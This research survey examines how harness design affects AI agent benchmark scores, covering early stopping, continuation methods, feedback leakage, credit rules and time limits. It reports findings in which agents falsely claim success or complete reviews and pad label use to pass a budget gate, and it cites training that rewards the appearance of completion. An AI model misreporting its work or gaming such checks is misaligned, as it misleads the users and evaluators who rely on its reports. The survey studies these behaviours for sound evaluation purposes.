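| *CodeActionBench* | The agent reports success after a failed attempt | Failed attempts, three agents | 15.0%, 26.8% and 34.2% |
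| Smyth and colleagues | The agent claims a complete review but left files unopened | Incomplete reviews | 52.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | The report contains any false or unsupported claim about the work | All reports | 37.2% |

The rates depend heavily on which runs are counted. Advani's 616 false claims on tau2-bench make up 36% of the failed runs but only 6% of all runs. The AppWorld figure leaves out two agent designs that always reported success when they finished, along with runs that ended without a verdict. Smyth and colleagues designed their tasks to make thorough reviewing difficult, because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying their rates to agent work in general.

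A tight budget can also lower an agent's rate of false claims and make it look more honest, because an agent that hits its limit never gets to state its final judgment. In *CodeActionBench*, the agent using Astra had the lowest rate of false claims and ended 96% of its attempts by itself, while Claude Opus in Claude Code ended only 72%.

In the telecom simulations, the user could check the results independently, which may explain why false claims were rare there. Advani presents this only as a hypothesis, since it rests on 15 false claims in one type of task. The database example, where the user's restart exposed the error, is consistent with it.

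An agent that falsely claims to have finished may not believe the claim. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of completion, because a grader that sees only a convincing report can't tell whether the agent did the work. They didn't test this, but they note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical environments, found that some agents reported success after making no progress. These agents may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to exit. Some models also failed to report success. InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes but didn't report it in 201 of them.

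A harness could ask another model whether the agent has finished, but the answer may be unreliable. Advani tested five models as judges, and the best scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to accept confident language as evidence of success. Newer models may do better when they compare the claims with the agent's log. A detector that Yang and colleagues built with GPT-6 Astra scored 93% on real reports, and the same model scored about 80% when given only a simple question. These percentages aren't on Advani's scale, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the newer model.

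### How early claims bias scores

A false claim lowers the score only if the agent would have succeeded later within the budget, so the rates above limit how much false claims can lower the score. In Advani's airline data, 22% of runs failed and 45% of those ended in a false claim, or about 10% of all runs. Even if further work had made all of them succeed, the average score would have risen by only about 10 points. For telecom, the same calculation gives less than half a point.

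Stopping early should lower scores most on tasks that reward persistence. In *Async-RBench* (2026), for example, the agent has to respond to events as they arrive, and its first "finish" call ends the run. Any event it hasn't reached by then scores zero, so an agent that finishes after six of ten equally weighted events can't score more than 60%.

In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn a language model's abilities into a cheaper tool. Of the 60 results, 48 were clearly worse than the model itself, but only 21 runs ended because the budget ran out. At least 27 of the weak results therefore came from runs the agents ended themselves. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in particular often marked the task complete early. Nobody continued those runs, so it isn't known how many would have improved.

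Early completion claims can also distort comparisons, because models differ in how readily they stop. On tau2-bench, false claims accounted for 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. In an invented example, model A could solve 60 of 100 tasks within the budget and model B could solve 70. If A abandons 5 of its solvable tasks and B abandons 20, A scores 55% and B scores 50%, even though B is more capable. Stopping early doesn't always lower a model's rank, though. Opus 5.5 left a quarter of its time unused on OWE-Bench and still scored 41.6%, about the same as the 41.2% scored by GPT-6.1 Sol, which used nearly all of its time.

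Stopping early doesn't bias the score when more work wouldn't improve the result. In the OWE-Bench continuation experiment, an extra hour with the neutral instruction raised scores by an average of 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Scores rose by 2 to 3 points for both models on the building designs and for GPT-6.1 Sol on the memory layout, but Opus 5.5's memory-layout score fell by 5 points. On the aircraft task, some agents kept working past their best design and submitted a worse one. OWE-Bench grades the last submission, so those agents would have scored higher if they had stopped sooner. If the benchmark had credited the best submission instead, as McFadyen and colleagues did, the extra work could not have lowered their scores.

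## What happens when a harness makes an agent continue

An evaluator who suspects that an agent stopped too soon can make it continue and see what else it achieves. Evaluators have mainly used five methods: removing the tool that ends the task, sending a fixed message asking for more work, blocking submission until the agent has used its budget, handing the work to a fresh copy of the agent, or compacting the conversation so that the agent continues from a summary. The same model can do a lot of useful work under one method and very little under another.

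### Taking away the tool that ends the task

An early test of forced continuation, in *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), used models that are now several generations old. *PaperBench* gave agents up to 12 hours to replicate each of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. A language model then checked each replication against a list of requirements, and the score was the weighted share that the agent had met.

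The standard harness, BasicAgent, let agents end their own runs, but Starace and colleagues tried to discourage them from stopping early. They turned the submit tool into an "end task" tool that agents were meant to use only when they had completely finished, and they used the system prompt to tell agents to keep working until the time ran out. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet still finished early in many runs, often claiming that the instructions asked for only a partial replication.

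A second harness, IterativeAgent, made early finishing impossible:

1. The harness offers no tool for ending the task.
2. Each time it calls the model, it asks for only the next step towards replicating the paper.
3. If the model replies without calling a tool, the harness adds a message that asks for the next step and points out that plenty of time remains.
4. The run ends when the time runs out.

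| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

In *PaperBench*, the second harness nearly doubled o1's score and lowered Claude's by about 5 points. But the system prompt changed along with the stopping rule, and asking for one step at a time made models much less likely to finish early. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of o1's gain came from removing the tool and how much from the prompts.

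For Claude, the prompts are the more likely cause, because it was the one model that didn't often finish early and removing the tool should have changed little. Starace and colleagues thought the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. They suspected that Claude would overtake o1 again if a harness kept BasicAgent's prompts and only blocked the early exit, but didn't test this. Claude would have needed another 3.4 points on top of its BasicAgent score, and it already seldom ended those runs early.

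The extra time mostly led o1 to write more code. With IterativeAgent it met 43% of the requirements for written code, up from 20%. It did no better on the requirements for code that runs (4.5%, compared with 5.7%), and it matched none of the papers' results with either harness.

Tripling the time limit to 36 hours added little, taking o1's score to 26.0%. On four papers where Starace and colleagues graded the work at intervals, o1 mostly levelled off after the first hour. Human researchers overtook it after about a day, so there was clearly plenty left to do. If those four papers are typical, a harness that kept o1 working for one hour would have produced most of the gain.

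### A message, a gate and a handover

In June 2026, Fulcrum Research, an AI research group, compared four ways of getting more work out of an agent, Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems that a hidden judge would like. It could test a draft by having the judge score a batch of poems, and it chose the size of each batch. Each score, or label, counted against a fixed budget. A separate evaluation then scored the prompt the agent submitted. Left to itself, the agent used more labels when it had a larger budget, but a smaller share of that budget. The comparison of the four methods used a budget of 10,000 labels.

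The simplest method was a "work harder" loop. When the agent submitted its final prompt, the harness saved it, told the agent to look for improvements and let it continue. This soon stopped working. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually claimed to have exhausted its options or found the best prompt, and after that it kept replying but used no more labels. On average, these runs had more than half of their labels left.

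A submission gate saved the agent's work in the same way, but agents were told that the final evaluation would unlock only after they had used 95% of their labels. They then used nearly all of them, but late in the run they scored prompts they had already tested, in very large batches, just to reach the threshold. An evaluator who checked only budget use would have concluded that they worked hard to the end.

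In the third method, handoff, the harness shut the agent down when it submitted and started a fresh copy in the same workspace. The new copy received the saved prompt, a summary written by the previous agent and the files from every earlier evaluation, but not the conversation. If that copy submitted with labels left, another could take over.

The fourth method kept the same agent and compacted its conversation every 40,000 tokens, leaving only about the latest 5,000 tokens unchanged. Compaction can change how soon the agent decides to stop, but it doesn't make the agent continue after that decision.

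Handoff and compaction produced the highest scores. Handoff combined with a prompt telling the agent that the task could be learned roughly doubled the unmodified agent's score at every label budget. The main comparison of the four methods used this prompt throughout, and Fulcrum Research found that the prompt and harness reinforced each other, so the doubling is the result of both together. The experiments covered only one kind of task and used the same model as both agent and judge.

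### Continuing past the first stop on ExploitBench

Kang and colleagues tested continuation on much longer runs. On ExploitBench, they compared native stopping with forced continuation, both capped at 2,000 turns. More than 92% of the runs with native stopping ended early. In the continued runs, the harness answered each stop response with a fixed request to keep working and compacted the conversation at 850,000 tokens, a little below the models' limit of 1 million.

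ExploitBench verifies up to 16 capabilities on each task and credits a run for every one it demonstrates at any point. Across all 41 tasks, continuation raised the mean number of capabilities from 3.07 to 4.90 (about 60%) for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and from 3.02 to 5.39 (about 78%) for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The MiMo figure with continuation is based on a single run per task.

These averages compare separate runs, so chance could explain some of the difference. Kang and colleagues also looked at the continued runs after the agent first tried to stop. DeepSeek gained at least one more capability in 53 of 116 such runs, and MiMo did so in 22 of 41. Native stopping would therefore have ended about half of these runs before the agent made further gains within the budget.

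Continuation was also expensive. On the 21 tasks where a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had earned full marks, DeepSeek runs cost an average of $0.21 with native stopping and $3.36 with continuation, which is 16 times the cost for 70% more capabilities.

Most of the gains came early. DeepSeek added an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Over the same period, stop responses rose from 1% of turns to 42%. Each stop response uses up a turn in which the agent does no work, so an agent with a cap of 2,000 turns can end up working for far fewer.

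Repeated stopping was a good sign that progress had ended, at least temporarily. Kang and colleagues looked for the first point at which at least four of the agent's last 20 replies were stop responses. From then until the next compaction or the end of the run, DeepSeek made no further progress in 96.1% of cases and MiMo in 99.6%.

They then used this pattern in a method called SCoRe, which compacts the conversation when stop responses cluster instead of waiting for the context window to fill. SCoRe also changes the summary to present the agent's claims that something is impossible as unproven. The table gives the mean counts on the 21 tasks.

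| Policy | DeepSeek | MiMo |
|---|---|---|
| Native stopping | 3.51 | 4.10 |
| Continuation, with compaction near the context limit | 5.95 | 6.38 |
| Continuation, with SCoRe | 6.65 | 7.62 |

For DeepSeek, SCoRe was also about 16% cheaper than ordinary continuation, because its shorter conversations cost less to send back to the model. Its advantage remained on the full set of 41 tasks and with a different summary format.

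The evidence about which part of SCoRe helps is weaker. DeepSeek's count fell from 6.65 to 6.14 without the change to the summaries, and to 5.32 without the early compaction. But removing the early compaction leaves ordinary continuation with the changed summaries, and ordinary continuation scored 5.95. Either the changed summaries do harm on their own, or a difference of 0.6 can arise by chance, in which case SCoRe's lead of 0.7 over ordinary continuation for DeepSeek could also be chance. SCoRe's lead of 1.24 for MiMo is more convincing.

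More frequent compaction didn't help by itself. When Kang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 250,000 tokens, ordinary continuation compacted about 17 times per run instead of 3.5, and its count fell from 5.95 to 5.68. SCoRe's count dropped further, to 5.49. Kang and colleagues suspect that complex work needs long unbroken stretches and that each summary loses information. But Fulcrum Research got some of its best results by compacting every 40,000 tokens, so the right interval probably depends on how much of the earlier work the agent still needs.

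### Too little persistence, or a context that no longer helps

One explanation for these results is that agents lack persistence and decide to stop when they could still do useful work. If so, a message telling them to continue should be enough. The other explanation is that the context has become unhelpful. By the time an agent stops, its conversation may contain failed attempts, early assumptions and several statements that the job is done. If so, clearing the conversation should help more than any message.

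Messages telling an agent to continue do seem to work for a while. About half of the ExploitBench runs made progress after the first stop, although some of that progress may have come only after a later compaction. But Fulcrum Research also tried a long prompt urging the agent to make a real effort, and it had no positive effect.

*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme failure. In a system called CORAL, several agents had a budget of 1 billion tokens to speed up a program for graphics chips. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens, and the rest of the budget produced none. The agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal and waited, despite restarts and prompts to continue, and 98% of the final 1,500 sessions contained no tool calls. Each restart reopened the agent's old conversation, so the model began again from the text in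 which it had decided to stop.

The best evidence that clearing the conversation helps comes from a set of experiments in which no agent could end its run early. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, gave agents open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or scheduling jobs, and scored every solution they submitted. Whenever an agent halted, the harness resumed it with a short message. They then tested two changes at equal compute:

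- Flushing deletes the conversation but keeps all the files the agent has produced.
- Forking runs several copies of the agent from the same point and continues with whichever scores best.

On 11 tasks, the ordinary agent averaged 0.45 on a normalised scale. Flushing alone raised this to 0.55, forking alone to 0.57, and the two together to 0.71. The ordinary agents already compacted their conversations, so a summary evidently didn't provide the same benefit as a clean start.

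These experiments also show why a flat curve under forced continuation is weak evidence of a model's limit. On one task, Cai and colleagues ran the same agent eight times from the same starting point. The runs levelled off at scores between 68.3 and 100, and large gaps between them remained after much more compute. The run that levelled off at 68.3 had not reached the model's limit, because another run scored 100. Cai and colleagues compared the solutions and found that in each run the agent tended to keep refining its early ideas.

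A clean conversation doesn't guarantee new ideas. In one run on a packing problem, four fresh copies started from the same files. Three submitted solutions very close to the existing one. The fourth tried something quite different, and the run ended at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for ordinary runs. An agent can also return to the old approach because of what it reads in the files, which may be why flushing works better when several copies each make an attempt.

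If old files can also limit an agent's progress, a harness might do better to discard more of them. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) periodically deleted both the agents' conversations and the record of earlier solutions, then restarted from the best solution so far. On four tasks in heuristic programming, program optimisation and model training, the agents achieved more with the same budget.

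The method's success didn't extend to ExploitBench. When Kang and colleagues adapted it to keep only work that had already earned credit, DeepSeek's mean count was 5.17, compared with 5.95 when the model continued from summaries. This may be because the best solution to an optimisation problem contains most of what the agent has learned, while other tasks require the agent to remember what failed.

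Too much context can worsen an agent's results even when the agent starts fresh. In the system that Zhang and colleagues built, every agent starts with a new conversation, and the harness selects what to include. When they gave the agents that write code access to the full record of experiments and to one another's current solutions, the optimised program took 1,336 cycles to run, compared with an average of 1,112 under the usual restrictions. The 1,336 figure comes from a single run, but it suggests that the amount and relevance of the material matter as well as its age.

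The two explanations may overlap, because a cleaner context can make an agent more persistent. Fulcrum Research tested a version of handoff with a budget of 1,000 labels, most of which agents already used without any intervention. The harness showed the agent a budget of 200 labels, replaced it with a fresh copy when it submitted, and did this five times. Scores rose, but the agents used about 2.4 times as many tokens for nearly the same number of labels, so their improvement per token was much the same as before. The fresh copies apparently did better because they spent longer analysing each result.

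The summaries on ExploitBench suggest the same thing. When DeepSeek resumed from a summary that called some capability impossible, it went an average of 66 turns before its next stop response, compared with 116 when the summary didn't. For MiMo the averages were 81 and 109. An agent may stop sooner because it has just read that success is impossible, or harder tasks could lead to both the claims of impossibility and the early stops. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated these explanations.

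Sometimes neither more persistence nor a clean context is enough. On OWE-Bench, fresh runs given an extra hour barely improved finished solutions, but those agents couldn't see their real scores. On ExploitBench and in the experiments by Cai and colleagues and by Fulcrum Research, agents could measure their progress as they worked.

### Branching a run at the point where it stops

Kang and colleagues suggest controlled interventions at comparable points in a run. An evaluator could save the agent's files and conversation at its first stop response, then start several continuations from there. Each would receive the same request to keep working and the same number of tokens, counting input, output and reasoning.

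| Continuation | Conversation | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Kept | Kept |
| Edited history | Kept, except for statements that the work is finished or impossible | Kept |
| Clean conversation | Deleted, apart from the task description | Kept |
| New attempt | Deleted, apart from the task description | Deleted |

If agents only lack persistence, they should do as well with the full history as with the clean conversation, because the request to continue supplies what was missing. If the context is the problem, they should do better with the clean conversation. The edited history would show whether the problem comes from the agent's claims that it is finished, rather than from the conversation's length or the ideas in it. The new attempt would show how much the agent could gain from another try alone.

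The evaluator should also count tool calls, because scores alone wouldn't show why the continuations differ. If the clean conversation leads to twice as many tool calls as the full history, with the same gain per call, the full history was making the agent less likely to keep working. If both lead to the same number of calls but the clean conversation gains more from each, the full history was making the agent's work worse. If none of the continuations improves on the saved result, the model has probably reached its limit in that harness or can't tell a better solution from a worse one.

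The evaluator should repeat the test at the first cluster of stop responses, because the reason the agent stops could change during a run. A request to continue might be enough to restart the agent after its first stop but have no effect after its tenth.

Existing experiments come close to this design but don't quite match it. Cai and colleagues cleared conversations on a schedule, whether or not the agent had just tried to stop, and compared separate runs. Zhang and colleagues started several versions from shared checkpoints, but every version began with a new conversation, so they couldn't test whether keeping the old conversation does harm.

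The test would need about 90 continuations of each kind to distinguish a 30% chance of further progress from a 50% chance, with 80% power at the 5% significance level. It would need more if results on the same task tend to agree. This is feasible with cheaper models. Kang and colleagues already had 116 DeepSeek runs that continued past a first stop, which cost around $3 each on the easier tasks.

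## When continuation gives the agent extra help

The branching test assumes that the request to keep working gives the agent no information about its answer. Many harnesses don't meet that condition. They may also reveal that the answer was wrong, that the task is solvable or that a better answer exists. Part of the gain then comes from this information, and an evaluator who attributes it all to persistence will overestimate what the model could have done by working longer on its own.

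To separate the effect of more effort from that of extra information, an evaluator can ask whether the harness could have sent the same message without access to the grader, a reference solution or a person who knows the answer. A harness can ask the agent to keep working without such access, but needs it to tell the agent that its answer is wrong.

### How a harness gives information away

The most direct leak is oracle feedback, in which the agent learns the grader's verdict on a submission during the run. Suppose an agent thinks the answer is A with 90% probability, B with 6% and C with 4%. If the harness only asks it to continue, it will probably submit A again. If the harness reports that A is wrong, the agent's probability for B rises to 60% without any further work. The agent learns more from this feedback the more confident it was in the wrong answer. Agents are often overconfident,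 as the OWE-Bench forecasts showed.

If a harness ends a run at the first correct submission and otherwise asks for more work, an agent that knows this rule can infer from the request that its answer was wrong. The rule also helps an agent that doesn't know it, because the agent never gets the chance to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Continuing only METR's failed runs, as suggested earlier, would protect correct answers in the same way. An evaluator could check for this effect by sending the same request in some successful runs and counting how many then fail.

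A follow-up message may also contain instructions that the first prompt left out. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found this in an earlier experiment on writing text under set constraints. When they repeated it, feedback and revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%, but the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt. With a better first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

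An agent can learn from a numerical score that a better answer exists. On one benchmark in *When Agents Slow Down*, agents run a script that prints their official score, which includes results on hidden datasets. The agents are told that a score above 0.5 beats the reference result. An agent that scores 0.3 can therefore tell that a better result is possible, and after each change it finds out whether it did better on data it can't see.

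### Feedback on correctness

McFadyen and colleagues ran every task in their main experiment both with oracle feedback and with only an acknowledgement that the answer had been saved. On HealthBench, the feedback was the number of points earned. Both conditions used the same request to continue.

The table shows how many percentage points repeated submission added. This gain is the share of runs with at least one correct submission minus the share whose first submission was correct. For this comparison, McFadyen and colleagues counted a HealthBench answer as correct if it scored above the median.

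| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Significant effect of feedback on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | Yes |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | No |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | No |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | No |

The difference of 3.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro is significant, but the larger difference of 4.0 points on TerminalBench is not. The paper's averages imply that about 66% of TerminalBench runs eventually succeeded in both conditions. The gains differ because about 57% of first submissions were correct in the condition without feedback, compared with 53% in the condition with it. Agents make their first submission before they receive any feedback, so this difference is probably chance. The FrontierMath result is less informative, because 12 problems are too few to rule out a useful effect.

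On Humanity's Last Exam, about 24% of first submissions were correct with or without feedback, but about 33% of runs eventually succeeded without feedback and 49.5% with it. The agents had no tools on this benchmark, so they couldn't easily check their answers. Without feedback, 98% of runs ended because the agent kept submitting equivalent answers. With feedback, successful runs took slightly more submissions on average, which suggests that being told an answer was wrong kept agents searching rather than leading them to the correct answer faster. This feedback gives agents both information and a reason to make more effort, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

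Multiple-choice questions would have made the problem worse, and McFadyen and colleagues removed them from Humanity's Last Exam because an agent could find the answer by guessing. In an older study, Huang and colleagues let GPT-3.5 revise its answers to CommonSenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test, up to twice, and stopped as soon as an answer was correct. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guessing among the options not yet tried would have raised accuracy to about 88%.

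### Which submission earns the credit

A harness can also help through its scoring rule, without telling the agent anything. McFadyen and colleagues credit a run with its best submission. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 42, and an agent submits 36, then 42, and then has doubts and submits 48. The run scores 1 if the best submission counts, but 0 if the first or last one does. Here are ten invented runs without feedback:

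| What the agent submits | Runs | Correct by first | Correct by best | Correct by last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer throughout | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong, then right | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, right, then wrong | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answers only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

A user who receives the last answer gets six correct results. Best-submission scoring counts nine, because in three of the runs the agent submitted a correct answer and then discarded it. With oracle feedback, those three runs would have ended at the correct answer, and the user would have received nine correct results. Best-submission scoring gives the agent 9/10 in both conditions, so it does not measure this improvement. For the same reason, the gap between 9.3 and 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam may understate the value of feedback to someone who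 sees only the final answer.

When McFadyen and colleagues rescored their runs without feedback by the first or last submission, most solve rates fell. They say the rate on SWE-Bench Pro didn't fall because agents that reached a correct answer there stayed with it. That can only be true of the last submission, since the first scored 12.7 points lower than the best. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. A real product could use such a selector, because it works without access to the answer key.

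On HealthBench, taking the best score also favours answers that the judge scored too high by mistake. The judge's errors had a standard deviation of about 0.24. If an agent submitted three equally good answers and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest score would be about 0.2 too high on average. The true bias is probably smaller, because the judge's errors on the same conversation tend to be similar. Even so, some of the apparent loss after a good answer may be noise.

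Agents have become better at keeping good results. When GPT-3.5 had to decide for itself whether to change its CommonSenseQA answers, two rounds of revision reduced its accuracy from 75.8% to 41.8%. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven much newer models on 36 research and engineering tasks. The models' final scores averaged between 80.4% and 98.8% of the highest score reached during the run, depending on the model. However, these agents could measure their progress, which makes it easier to recognise the best version.

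Cole and colleagues estimated how much of a best-of-many score depends on the hidden grader. On OWE-Bench, taking the best of eight separate runs added 13.7 to 18.3 points for the seven strongest models. An agent that chose among the runs by its own scores on the visible cases would have kept about half of that gain, because the rest required information it didn't have.

### Telling the agent that the task is solvable

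In its poem-prompt experiments, Fulcrum Research tried sending the agent a short message that did not reveal what the hidden judge scored highly. The message said that the task was learnable and that some prompt would score close to the maximum, around 9 on the judge's scale, while a score of around 4 was far from the best possible. With the budget unchanged at 1,000 labels, this message raised GPT-5.5's normalised score from 0.133 to 0.412.

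This is arguably elicitation, because the agent still had to discover the judge's preferences with the same number of labels. If an agent gives up because it wrongly believes that a score of 4 is good, correcting that belief brings out an ability it already had. The message also seems to have changed how hard agents worked. In a related test with Claude Opus 4.6 and a larger budget, agents given a prompt that combined this message with general advice on searching used fewer labels but about 1.3 times as many tokens.

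But the message is also a hint, because it contains facts that only someone familiar with the task could know. Fulcrum Research's long prompt urging agents to make a real effort had no positive effect, so encouragement alone probably doesn't explain the gain. No user can tell an agent that an open mathematical problem has a solution, and an attacker may not know whether a system has a flaw. A score with this message shows what the model can do when someone already knows that success is possible.

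Much stronger hints can make a model look far more capable than it does without them. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) gave models problems with several valid solutions. On problems with six solutions, models produced the lowest-ranked one 4% to 10% of the time without a hint. When the prompt included facts that identified a particular solution, they produced that solution 95% to 100% of the time on average. The paper concludes only that models can recover the solution with that information, not that they had considered it without the cue. Fulcrum Research's message was a far weaker hint because it identified no solution, but its scores also show only what models can do with the added help.

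An evaluator could keep the message from revealing whether a task is solvable by sending it on every task, including impossible ones. The sender then wouldn't need to know which tasks are solvable. The message would also have to leave out the target score of 9, which comes from knowledge of the task. If scores on the solvable tasks still rose, the evaluator could reasonably call the gain elicitation. The downside would be the extra tokens used on impossible tasks, which the evaluator could measure. Fulcrum Research didn't run this version.

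### When real users and attackers get the same feedback

A common reply to the objection is that people outside the laboratory often find out whether an attempt worked, for instance from a test suite, so withholding that feedback would make the evaluation less realistic. McFadyen and colleagues accept this mainly for tasks that something outside the model can check.

Extra help is easiest to justify when a test estimates what an attacker could do. AISI's cyber agents learned only whether they had succeeded, and a real attacker would usually learn at least that. Crediting the best attempt is also reasonable, because one successful attack may be enough. But the tests are easier than real attacks in some ways. Whoever writes a capture-the-flag puzzle makes sure it has a solution, so an agent that recognises the format knows there is one to find. A real target may have no usable flaw, and a failed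 attempt may alert its defenders.

For software tasks, how realistic the feedback is depends on which tests supply it. Developers can run a project's own tests as often as they like, but they don't have access to a benchmark's hidden tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, oracle feedback came from the benchmark's grading tests, which may check behaviour that the visible tests don't cover. The 18-point gap between visible and hidden cases on OWE-Bench shows how much the two kinds of test can differ. An evaluator who wants realistic feedback could give the agent some of the tests and grade its work on the rest.

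| Purpose of the score | Realistic feedback | Submission to credit |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating what an attacker could do | Whether the attack worked | Best |
| Choosing an agent for a software project | The project's own tests | Last |
| Choosing an agent for expert advice | Usually none | Last |
| Deciding whether an agent can work unsupervised | Only what the agent can find out for itself | Last |

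Huang and colleagues pointed out that someone who already has the answer to a mathematics problem has little reason to ask a language model for it. An evaluator can still use oracle feedback on such problems to measure what a model could do with a perfect checker, but a user without one shouldn't expect the same results.

### Controls that separate effort from information

Comparing feedback with a single attempt combines the value of the information with the value of trying again. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated them using small programming models and 378 short problems. After a failure, the model got up to eight retries under one of four conditions:

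- In blind resampling, it received the original problem again and nothing else.
- In the placebo condition, it also saw its failed program and a notice that the program was incorrect.
- In the feedback condition, it saw the program and the test output, including the expected result.
- In the reflection condition, it also had to explain the failure before rewriting the program.

| Model size | Blind resampling | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
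|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The smallest model scored 6.1 points lower with feedback than with blind resampling, even though feedback appears to add 12.2 points to its first-attempt score of 56.6%. Test output made no significant difference compared with the placebo at any model size. Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), another study of small programming models, also found that no form of feedback beat blind resampling at an equal budget.

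These results may not apply to frontier agents. The penalty shrank as the models' first attempts improved, and in *Interaction Scaling* the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4 did better with feedback than with independent attempts once it had 5,000 tokens. Blind resampling also gets help from the grader, because the harness uses the tests to decide when to stop and counts any attempt that passes. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that many guesses and a reliable checker could be enough for good performance without any critique.

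For long agent runs, an evaluator could use these conditions, with the same total token budget in each:

| Condition | What the agent receives after a submission |
|---|---|
| New attempt | The original task, in a fresh workspace |
| Neutral continuation | The same request to keep working, whether the answer is right or wrong |
| Verdict | The request, and whether the answer is correct |
| Verdict with details | The same, plus the results of the failed checks |
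| Irrelevant details | The same, but with results that belong to a different submission |

Comparing native stopping with neutral continuation measures the effect of more effort, if both conditions score the last submission. Comparing neutral continuation with the verdict condition measures the combined effect of learning that an answer is wrong and having a reason to continue. The last condition adapts a placebo from *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026). That placebo kept the form and amount of feedback but no longer matched each test to the faults it had detected. If irrelevant details raised scores as much as accurate ones, the content of the accurate details would not explain the gain.

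Once an agent knows whether the harness accepted its change, seeing the measured values may add little. In an experiment in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), agents that learned only whether a change was accepted averaged 110, and agents that also saw the measured values averaged 113. Each condition had only three runs, and their ranges overlapped, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference large enough to matter.

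## How time limits, hardware and the division of compute affect results

A time limit ends any run that reaches it, so a longer limit gives those runs more time to succeed. An agent that knows its limit may also plan around it, for instance by testing fewer ideas when it expects less time, so the limit can change the score even of a run that finishes hours before the deadline. OWE-Bench, whose agents decide when to submit, provides the best evidence on both effects.

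### Six models, from minutes to hours

Cole and colleagues ran six models on all 26 OWE-Bench tasks at seven time limits, ranging from 1/128 to half of each task's usual time. For an eight-hour task, the shortest limit is less than four minutes. They changed only the limit and the time stated in the instructions.

| Model | Score at 1/128 | At 1/16 | At 1/4 | At full time | Share of the limit used |
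|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9% | 14.3% | 34.1% | 54.6% | 82–88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1% | 21.1% | 32.3% | 44.2% | 95–106% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3% | 9.5% | 21.4% | 41.6% | 60–75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7% | 17.7% | 32.1% | 41.2% | 95–106% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1% | 4.1% | 8.7% | 12.4% | 56–94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 11.8% | 74–103% |

Some shares exceed 100% because the harness checks the clock only between turns.

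Every model did better with more time, but the limit affected them differently. The shortest limit cut off 90% of Astra's runs, 75% of Sol's and only 1% of Opus's. None of Opus's runs were cut off at longer limits, yet it scored about half as much with a quarter of the time as with all of it. Cut-offs can't explain that loss, because Opus stopped by itself after using a fairly constant share of whatever limit it had.

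The agent in the ten-run example stopped at 5 million tokens whatever the cap, but Opus stops later when the limit is longer, so a longer limit can raise its score without any continuation message. Therefore, even if no run reached the limit, an evaluator can't conclude that the limit was long enough.

The GPT models gained roughly 5 points from each doubling of the time limit. The Claude models gained about 2 points per doubling at the shortest limits and about 10 at the longest. Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time, but Fable was level at a quarter and 10 points ahead with the full time.

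Part of the difference in scores may come from how the models handle waiting. At the shorter limits, the median GPT run spent at least 93% of its time in model calls, while the Claude models spent much of theirs waiting for commands to finish. In a small sample of runs, the GPT models started about a third of their commands in the background so that they could keep working, compared with about one in seven for the Claude models. A wait takes up a larger share of a run that lasts only a few minutes, but nobody has tested whether the way the models handle waiting explains the difference in scores.

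*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change of leader with a harness that prompts agents to continue if they try to finish early. Agents have 12 or 24 hours for each of its 25 tasks, which involve improving the software that trains and runs AI models. Astra led overall after a quarter of the time, and Opus 5.5 led after half. Both measurements came from the same runs, so planning for different deadlines can't explain the change.

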